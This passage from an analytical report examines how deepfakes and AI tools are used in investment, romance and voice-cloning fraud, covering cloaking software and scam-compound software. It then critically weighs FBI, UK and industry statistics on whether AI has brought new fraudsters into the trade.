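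Meta can make it harder for scammers to reach victims. In its own tests, checking advertisers' identities cut scam ads by up to 29% in markets that required it, such as Taiwan, although the company then showed some of the blocked ads to people elsewhere. A special team also cut the share of Meta's China revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. The cost of reaching victims therefore depends partly on Meta's decisions, regardless of the price of deepfakes.

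### Hiding the scam page

A platform that checks where an ad leads would easily recognise a fake trading site, so fraudsters use cloaking software, which examines each visitor's location, device and how they reached the site. It shows the scam to likely victims and a harmless page to everyone else, including the people and programs that review ads.

*Inside Keitaro Abuse* (2026), by the network security company Infoblox and the advertising security firm Confiant, studied how criminals misuse one such program. Keitaro is a commercial product that helps advertisers track their campaigns, and an operator can have it running within minutes. Over four months from October 2025, the researchers found about 15,500 domains where criminals were using it.

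The figure of 15,500 domains covers all the malicious use that Infoblox and Confiant found, by many separate groups. Investment fraud was the largest category, but some of the activity involved malware or giveaway scams. The AI Incident Database attributes the domains to an "AI-Themed Investment Scam Network" in the title of incident 1486, but the figure doesn't measure the size of Quantum AI or any other single scheme.

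One of those groups, which Confiant calls FaiKast (short for "Fake AI News Broadcast"), does promote Quantum AI. Its ads show deepfakes of television news anchors, adapted to the viewer's language, currency and local news. In Canada, the ads lead to a near-perfect copy of the CBC News website, with invented reader comments and pictures of Prime Minister Mark Carney. The page urges the reader to sign up for a cryptocurrency platform, variously called Quantum AI, Pyravelon or Tyveralon. The changing names suggest that the brand matters less to the group than the method.

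The AI Incident Database's *Victims of deepfake-enabled fraud* page describes ads on Reddit in June 2026 that led to similar pages imitating the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian*. These pages pressed readers to leave their contact details and make deposits.

Infoblox's *No Reach, No Risk* (2026), the second part of the study, argues that Keitaro lowers the barrier to entry because it combines three tools that criminals often buy separately. It also reports that stolen licences are widespread, particularly among the more sophisticated criminals. Keitaro evidently saves experts time too, so its popularity doesn't show that most of its criminal users are beginners.

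Keitaro's maker, Apliteni, acted quickly on the researchers' reports and cancelled the accounts of more than a dozen groups. But some of the criminals were running illicit copies of Keitaro, so they had no accounts to cancel.

Some fraudsters don't use cloaking. Confiant follows a group it calls WickedWally, which tries to pass for an ordinary marketing business and makes fake news videos about debt relief and benefits for older Americans. Its website has a simple chatbot that "qualifies" visitors for a benefit that doesn't exist. They then have to phone a call centre, where people press them for personal and financial information.

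### From the contact form to the payment

After someone fills in the form on an investment site, a person posing as an "account manager" usually phones repeatedly to get a first payment, according to Infoblox. The largest losses tend to come later. The AI Incident Database's *Targets of scams* page describes Judy Skene, a retiree in Ontario who reportedly lost nearly $1 million. A deepfake of Carney on Facebook drew her in, and scammers later persuaded her to cash in her retirement funds, mortgage her flat and take a cash advance on her credit card.

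The same video must have reached many people who would never have mortgaged their homes. Someone had to find out what Skene owned, answer her doubts and talk her through each transaction. A fake trading account makes this easier, because the operators can display any balance they like, and a victim who thinks her money is growing has a reason to add more. The website takes little skill to make, since it doesn't have to trade anything.

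A small group can manage all this. According to the AI Incident Database's *Global victims targeted by scams* page, Spanish police arrested six people in April 2025 over deepfake ads that allegedly cost 208 victims €19 million, or about €91,000 each. The fraudsters posed as financial advisers and officials. They also targeted some victims again with a "recovery" scam, offering to help get the lost money back. The group may have had more than six members, but it was far smaller than the one in Taipei, where 57 people were indicted.

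The fraudsters also need somewhere to receive the money. An account in their own name would lead the police to them, so they may use someone else's, or a cryptocurrency wallet, and move the money on quickly. In one fraud in the Reuters series, someone took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend, and at least four other military colleagues lost money. Police helped trace C$65,000 to bank accounts in Nigeria but had little hope of getting it back.

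The recruiter's case also shows that a scammer can impersonate someone without a deepfake. The fraudster posted a picture of a fake badge with her face on it, but relied mostly on her hijacked account.

Cryptocurrency is easier to move across borders, but the authorities can sometimes freeze it, so a fraudster who has solved every earlier problem can still lose the proceeds. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports that American authorities have restrained more than $700 million in cryptocurrency tied to the laundering of US fraud victims' money.

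Pump-and-dump schemes, such as the one in Sweden, avoid part of the problem because victims don't send money to the organisers, who still need trading accounts. In a similar American case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters. Facebook and Instagram ads had led victims to WhatsApp groups run by people in China who posed as US investment advisers.

### Inside a scam compound

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, where criminal organisations keep large numbers of workers to defraud people online. Some workers go voluntarily, but traffickers lure or abduct many others. Most of the work is "pig-butchering", in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months before suggesting a fake investment.

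The Associated Press's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. Most presumably never paid, but no one could write to that many strangers in so many languages without a lot of help from software.

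The title of incident 1588 in the AI Incident Database connects this kind of forced work with a program called KT. Michael Di Girolamo's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined KT and a rival suite called 007TG. KT gives a worker access to accounts on 14 social media and messaging platforms and uses ChatGPT and three other services to translate conversations in more than 100 languages. Its role-play chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, retains facts about a profession and suggests replies, so a worker with little education can pose as an expert. KT also stores the conversations and can translate them into Chinese, so Chinese-speaking supervisors can read what their workers write.

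007TG offered something closer to ordinary office software. One program collected messages from 15 platforms, drafted replies and tracked targets the way a company tracks customers, so one scammer could pass a victim to another. A second program monitored the workers by taking random screenshots of their desktops and using AI to produce reports on their behaviour.

007TG listed 13 products, including temporary phone numbers, virtual payment cards and software for running many accounts at once, so customers could buy most of what they needed to contact victims from one supplier. Like Haotian AI, the live face-swap company, 007TG advertised on Telegram. It closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers, although several marketplaces that served scammers were also in trouble around that time.

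The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) links 007TG to at least four scam networks that together took in at least $75 million. Nobody has established how much of that money came from frauds that used the software. Di Girolamo, who is also cautious, worked from interviews, marketing material and the programs' code. These sources show what the products could do more clearly than how often anyone used each feature.

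The developers designed most of these features for human workers. Someone has to send a suggested reply, and a screenshot of a desktop is useful only if an employee is sitting at it. AI made Koorimannil much faster, but his bosses still found it worthwhile to keep and guard him.

Other accounts of the compounds are consistent with this. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports on a Kenyan named Okindo, who said he had to pose as a wealthy investor and approach dozens of American estate agents a week. The Japan Times published his description of a room with hundreds of forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages. Reuters couldn't verify everything he said, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he had been in a compound.

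OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network of accounts, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to create false identities and translate messages to targets. Some members also used it to draft internal announcements, which suggests an organization with staff rather than a beginner working alone.

Compounds are also still recruiting workers. After the authorities damaged KK Park, the compound where Okindo had been held, thousands of people scattered to other scam companies, and FRONTLINE found Telegram full of job advertisements aimed at them. The Associated Press reported at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since that crackdown in autumn 2025. If software could already run the whole scam, compound owners would have little reason to build housing for so many people.

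In one scheme, however, software seems to have taken over at least part of the conversation that scam compounds still assign to people. Infoblox investigated the scheme, which was aimed mainly at Japan and used ads to lead people into chats with what Infoblox called "AI-style" bots. It mapped more than 23,000 related domains, and some victims reported losing up to ¥10 million (about US$63,000). The phrase "AI-style" leaves some doubt about whether a language model wrote the replies or the bots followed a script.

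### How little a family-emergency call needs

A phone scam that uses a cloned voice skips most of these stages. Atherton's August list includes a man in Washington who reportedly lost $13,000 in March 2026 to a caller using an imitation of his daughter's voice. The caller in such a scam needs a phone, a sample of the voice, some knowledge of the family and a way to be paid, but no advertiser account, cloaking software, false news site or fake trading platform.

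One person could carry out this whole fraud in an evening, at least if the victim agrees to pay in a form the fraudster can collect without help. Mylius's phrase "effectively no barrier to entry" describes this fraud better than it describes any other in the database. Still, someone had to control the accounts that the QR codes led to in the Indore case, and the mother in California wired her money to Mexico, where somebody presumably had to pick it up.

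Each voice-cloning call takes the fraudster time and may fail. The California scammers spent five hours on the phone to get $5,400. An investment scam costs much more to set up, but it can take more from each victim, who may have a house to mortgage. Cheap voice cloning could therefore attract many beginners without their scams accounting for a large share of the money lost.

### Whether AI has brought in newcomers

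AI has brought unskilled workers into fraud. Di Girolamo found that translation software lets compounds recruit people whatever languages they speak. Koorimannil's native language is Malayalam, and his targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. But an existing criminal organisation ran the business. It used AI to make him, a trafficked beginner, productive, and it kept control of the accounts and the money.

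Most readers would instead take "anyone can do it" to mean that an outsider could set up such a fraud and profit from it. Horwitz's test is the best evidence for this. For a few hundred dollars, he found an agency within minutes and had enquiries within days. He was already investigating the trade, which probably helped, but he needed no criminal contacts to reach people willing to invest.

An internal Meta analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. New accounts often belong to returning advertisers, since those who are banned can come back under new names, so the figure may overstate the number of newcomers. The analysis also dates from before cheap voice cloning and realistic video were widely available, which makes it difficult to attribute the pattern to AI.

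Meta's advertising revenue suggests that large operators have a big share of the business. Reuters reported that four fraudulent campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month. That averages about $17 million per campaign, more than any beginner would spend on Facebook ads. The $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud comes to about $583 million a month. If all four campaigns belonged to that category, they made up around 11% of it.

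Established groups can also survive losses that would put a newcomer out of business. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* describes an international operation, with Meta among the organisers, that disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts and took down servers used by compounds. A large organisation can replace lost accounts as a routine expense, while someone who has only one may have to start again.

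On this evidence, AI seems to have helped established groups more than it has helped people start new ones, but investigators are also much more likely to notice established groups. They can learn about a compound from satellite images, escaped workers and leaked files, while a man who makes a few thousand dollars from his bedroom may leave only a police report that nobody connects to him. The AI Incident Database can't correct for this because its records seldom identify the fraudster, let alone show whether it was a first attempt.

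Criminal forums might show more, since beginners go there to ask for help and experienced sellers complain about what isn't working. A Meta review of such communities in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on its platforms than on Google. But people who ask how to clone a voice may never try to use it, and those who succeed have little reason to report back. Criminal histories would be a better test. If AI were bringing in large numbers of new offenders, the share of people arrested for impersonation fraud who had no earlier connection to fraud should rise, especially among those who worked alone.

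## What fraud figures show about the spread of deepfake scams

The claim that deepfake fraud is now common needs evidence from outside the AI Incident Database, and the best official count comes from the United States. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the people and businesses that complained of online crime in 2025 mentioned AI, and they reported losses of $893 million. British banks and police, security companies and academics have published other figures, but most cover either fraud of every kind or only cases that reached the news.

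### Complaints to the FBI

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's reporting office for online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses.

The FBI applies its "AI Related" label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, so the label doesn't require a deepfake. The FBI's examples include chatbots that write emails in the style of a chief executive. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes fraudsters who used commercial chatbots to build fake websites that steal personal information. A victim of the Quantum AI scheme might mention AI simply by naming the platform.

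| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type's complaints | Losses | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
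| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI losses, which fits Atherton's emphasis on fake endorsements. Family-emergency calls account for much less. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams at just over $5 million, and its wording doesn't make clear whether all of them involved a cloned voice.

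The FBI's full breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the AI complaints, so about 40% of them have no listed type. About a quarter of all complaints also have no listed type.

The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Most of this difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which causes large losses whether or not AI is involved, makes up 19% of AI complaints but 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. For all other crimes, the averages were about $14,500 and $13,100.

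These figures can't show a trend, because the FBI did not record the label before 2025. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a paper that compares research on deepfakes with the harm they have caused, credits the FBI with documenting "rapid growth" in fraud using synthetic media, with losses "in the billions". That is hard to reconcile with the FBI's report, which puts total losses involving AI of any kind below $1 billion and gives no earlier figure for comparison.

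### What victims know about AI

A complaint records what the victim believed. If *a* is the true share of frauds that involved AI, the share of complaints that mention it is

*m* = *sa* + *f*(1 − *a*)

where *s* is the proportion of AI-fraud victims who mention AI, and *f* is the proportion of other victims who mention it anyway. The FBI's figure for *m* is 2.2%. If only a quarter of AI-fraud victims mention it and nobody else does, the true share is about 9%. If 1% of the other victims also mention AI, it drops to about 5%. Nobody has measured *s* or *f*, and small changes in *f* matter a lot because so many complaints have nothing to do with AI.

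The value of *s* is probably low. A woman who spent two months chatting with "Ella from Singapore" has no way to know that software translated the messages. Victims of fake endorsements may be more likely to notice, at least afterwards, since someone who invested because of a video of Elon Musk usually learns that Musk never made the recommendation.

Fraud victims can also wrongly blame AI. They have learned from news reports to assume that a perfect imitation is a cloned voice, and they may find it less embarrassing to have lost money to an advanced technology than to an ordinary liar. Police officers and bank staff who help with complaints read the same news and may make the same mistake.

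The FBI is confident that under-reporting is the larger problem. It compares the $632 million in investment losses that victims linked to AI with the total of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many people don't recognise AI's part in a scam. The gap doesn't prove this, because it would be the same if most investment frauds used no AI. The FBI may well be right, given how scam compounds use ChatGPT, but it needs evidence from the fraudsters' side to show it.

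Among complainants aged 60 or over, 1.6% mentioned AI, compared with 2.4% of everyone else. Fraudsters may use AI less against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it. The older complainants who did mention AI lost $352 million, or 39% of all AI-related losses.

Surveys can reach people who never file a complaint, but they depend on what respondents believe, and their results are easy to misread. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on what criminals can do with small AI models, describes voice-cloning fraud as "affecting ∼25% of Americans". In the McAfee survey behind that number, 25% of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had, so one victim with a large family could account for a dozen of those answers.

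### The £9.4 billion in British losses

The Guardian's article on the roundup said British consumers had lost £9.4 billion to fraud. TechCentral.ie repeated the figure as losses to "AI fraud" in the first nine months of 2025. The apparent source is Cifas' *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), a press release from a British fraud-prevention service. The release covers scams of all kinds and gives no figure for deepfakes. It mentions AI only in a banking software executive's remark about modern criminals' tactics.

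The nine-month period is also wrong. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance between 26 February and 10 March 2025 and asked about the previous 12 months, so most of the losses must date from 2024 and none from after 10 March 2025. The press release came out that November, which may be where the nine months came from.

One in five respondents said scammers had taken money from them, an average of £878.60 each. The national total is

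total = number of adults × share who lost money × average loss

which gives £9.4 billion for about 53.5 million adults. The average rests on roughly 400 people, so a handful of very large losses could change it a good deal. Opinium dealt with this by removing the top 2% to 5% of reported losses. Shopping scams were the most common type and affected 45% of the victims. A shop that takes payment for a coat and never sends it has little need of a deepfake.

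British banks count much smaller losses. The consumer organisation Which? reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted almost £1.3 billion stolen by criminals in 2025. Of this, £576.4 million was authorised fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making a bank transfer. There were 248,070 such cases, and the losses were 19% higher than the year before. Some of the gap between £1.3 billion and £9.4 billion must come from victims who never told their bank. But 77% of the victims in the Cifas survey said they had reported the scam to their payment service, so unreported scams are unlikely to explain the whole gap. People may also call a disappointing purchase a scam when the bank treats it as a dispute.

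Figures for a single type of fraud also differ. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK fraud losses reach four-year high* gives UK Finance's figure for investment scam losses in 2025 as £221.5 million, up 40%. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, which uses City of London Police data, gives £879.8 million from 34,673 reports. The police figure is about four times as high, perhaps because it includes money that victims sent by routes other than bank transfer. Reports to the police rose by 31%, but the police cautioned that an increase in fraud was not the only reason.

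None of these totals separates deepfakes from other methods, and no official British estimate appears to do so. The banks' data on where scams begin does limit how much of the losses could have come from cloned phone calls. UK Finance (2026) attributes 28% of authorised-fraud losses, or about £161 million, to scams that started by telecommunications, including calls that involved no voice cloning. Another 24% of losses had no known starting point.

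If AI-related losses made up the same share of fraud losses in Britain as in America (4.3%), they would come to about £55 million of the banks' total, or £400 million of the survey's. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because there is no particular reason to think the two countries' shares are the same.

The bank total has changed meaning in the same way as the £9.4 billion. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, lists £1.28 billion of "UK fraud" among the notable results of criminals' use of AI, though the OECD warns readers not to treat these summaries as its official view.

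### Counts of reported cases

Cybernews sorted all 346 incidents that the AI Incident Database then listed for 2025 by type. TechRound reports that 132 were frauds, of which 107, or 81%, used deepfakes. In one, a Florida woman lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. In another, a British widow lost about £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

The 81% covers only frauds that editors had accepted as AI incidents, so it doesn't mean that 81% of all fraud, or even of fraud that uses AI, involves deepfakes. The database is built from news reports, which rarely cover less visible uses of AI, such as a fraudster correcting their grammar with a chatbot. Voice&Data took the count as evidence that incidents had risen sharply, but that claim requires a comparison with earlier years and is subject to all the biases of news coverage.

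The FBI received more than 200 complaints mentioning AI for every deepfake fraud that Cybernews found, and the FBI's complaints come mainly from one country. The two categories differ, but the ratio gives a rough idea of how little of this crime the database records.

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), published in a Taylor & Francis journal, analysed 167 documented cases of AI and deepfake fraud from around the world between 2019 and 2025. That averages about 24 a year, far fewer than Cybernews found in one database for a single year, so the study covers only a selection of cases. It uses routine activities theory, which holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian, such as a bank's fraud check, is there to prevent it.

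It found a sharp rise after 2022, when generative AI tools became available to the public. Early cases mostly involved companies, while later ones increasingly involved individuals. Losses shifted the same way, but more slowly. This pattern could have arisen because cheaper tools made smaller targets worth pursuing, or because journalists first covered deepfakes as a threat to corporate treasurers and later began reporting on pensioners.

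The study cites China as evidence that regulation can reduce people's exposure to AI fraud. This may be right, but published cases are a poor test, since a country can have few of them because its newspapers report few. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) lists 111 deepfake incidents in China, the fourth-highest number in the world, though these include many that aren't fraud.

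Surfshark, which sells privacy software, combined the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor and a list kept by the voice company Resemble AI. It found 2,430 deepfake incidents between January 2020 and September 2026, including 768 frauds with reported losses of $3.91 billion.

| Year | Deepfake incidents of all kinds | Reported fraud losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | |
| 2021 | 19 | |
| 2022 | 41 | |
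| 2023 | 170 | $83 million for 2020 to 2023 |
| 2024 | 399 | $335 million |
| 2025 | 970 | $2.52 billion |
| 2026, to September | 809 | $972 million |

Reported deepfake fraud grew very rapidly in 2025, but growth has slowed during 2026. Incidents were up 47% on the year before in the first quarter, 23% in the second and 3% in the third. Losses fell in each quarter, from $1.26 billion at the end of 2025 to $206 million in the third quarter of 2026. Late reports will probably raise the recent figures, so it is too early to say that deepfake fraud has levelled off.

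A few very large cases dominate the losses. The 25 frauds that began with a video call cost an average of $14.5 million each. Losses from the 93 that began with a phone call averaged almost $2 million, hundreds of times what the California mother lost. Ordinary family-emergency calls evidently add little to this total.

The growth rate also depends on the sources. An earlier version of Surfshark's count, without the OECD data, had 150 incidents for all of 2024 and 580 for the first half of 2025, a nearly eightfold rise in the yearly rate. The new version has 399 incidents for 2024 and 970 for 2025, about two and a half times as many. Much of the earlier surge came from an incomplete count for 2024.

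### Large percentages from small bases

A growth rate divides the increase by the starting number:

growth = 100% × (new − old) / old

A modest increase from a small starting number produces a large percentage. Surfshark's incident count grew by 315% in 2023, from 41 to 170, and by 143% in 2025, from 399 to 970. The 2025 increase was larger in absolute terms, at 571 incidents compared with 129 in 2023, so a reader who saw only the percentages would place the boom in the wrong year.

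Companies that sell identity checks often publish figures of this kind. One of them, Shufti, projects that deepfake identity fraud will grow by 495% in 2026, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Shufti expects deepfaked documents, which were 11.9% of the 2025 total, to grow by 3,892%.

Together, these two projections imply that forged documents account for nearly all of the forecast 495% growth. If the 2025 total is 100, documents make up 11.9 of it. Growth of 3,892% would take documents to about 475, and growth of 495% would take the total to 595. Everything else, including face swaps, would rise from 88 to 120, or about 36%. The 495% forecast also covers attempts to get past a bank's identity-check software, not scams that persuade someone to send money.

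Other figures suggest that identity fraud is falling. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), who work for the verification company Sumsub, wrote that it was declining worldwide while attacks grew more complex. In Britain, losses to ID fraud fell by 12% in 2025, from £61.5 million to £54 million, according to FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, credits better prevention. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject but would not obviously want to advertise a decline in fraud, which makes these figures a little more believable.

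Blockchain-analysis firms can trace payments between cryptocurrency wallets and link a wallet to a known scam, but payment records don't show the video or phone call that led to a payment. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), another AI-generated summary, attributes a 1,400% rise in impersonation scams and $14 billion in losses to AI tools, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis. A 1,400% rise means 15 times as many scams, but the summary doesn't give the starting number.

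The $14 billion almost certainly includes much fraud that didn't involve deepfakes. The FBI recorded $11.4 billion in losses from complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, and complaints that also mentioned AI accounted for $659 million of that, or 5.8%. Even if victims had missed AI in four out of five cases that involved it, its share would be under a third.

### More fraud or more fraudsters

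None of these figures counts fraudsters. The number of successful frauds is

successful frauds = offenders × attempts per offender × share of attempts that succeed

A gang that uses translation software to approach twice as many people adds as much to the fraud total as a second gang would. Only a rise in the number of offenders, particularly those without experience or backing, would show that the barrier to entry had fallen.

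Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether several AI harms were getting worse, but they had no count of how many people had been attacked, because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attempts go unreported. They labelled deepfake scams "unclassifiable". They could classify voice-clone fraud only by comparing it with everyone who could in principle be targeted, which they called a rather weak denominator. They thought even a rough estimate of the number of people actually attacked would be more useful.

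Court files are the most direct source on offenders. *Love, lies, and larceny* examined the files of 100 cybercriminals convicted in Nigeria, 80 of them for online romance fraud, to profile the offenders. The study isn't about AI, but researchers could do the same for deepfake fraud, recording who supplied each fake and the offender's criminal history. They would have to repeat this for several years to see a change, and they would still miss anyone the police hadn't caught. No such series seems to exist.

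Cost per attempt is easier to estimate. A fraud is worth trying, in purely financial terms, if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *L* is the usual takings and *c* is the cost of one attempt. At the $8 or so that Horwitz paid for each enquiry, a fraud that brings in $1,000 has to succeed more than eight times in 1,000. At $1, once in 1,000 is enough. Cheaper attempts therefore make poorer targets and clumsier fraudsters viable.

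*Small models, big threats* estimates the computing needed for each step of a voice-cloning campaign, starting with collecting audio from social media. A full cost estimate would also have to include everything else a scam needs, and nobody appears to have tracked the combined price of those things over time.

In the FBI's data on cryptocurrency investment fraud, complaints rose by 48% in 2025 and total losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, from roughly $139,000 to $117,000. This could be a slight sign that many newcomers are arriving, since beginners presumably steal less per victim. But the average would also fall if established gangs started approaching less wealthy people, or if victims realised sooner that they had been cheated. The FBI attributes these scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use forced labour.

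The average loss in investment complaints that mention AI is $145,000, which doesn't look like the work of beginners. But a few very large losses could raise the average even if most were small, and the FBI doesn't publish the median. It would help if the FBI broke down AI complaints by size of loss, especially if it also recorded how many led back to the same bank account, phone number or cryptocurrency wallet.
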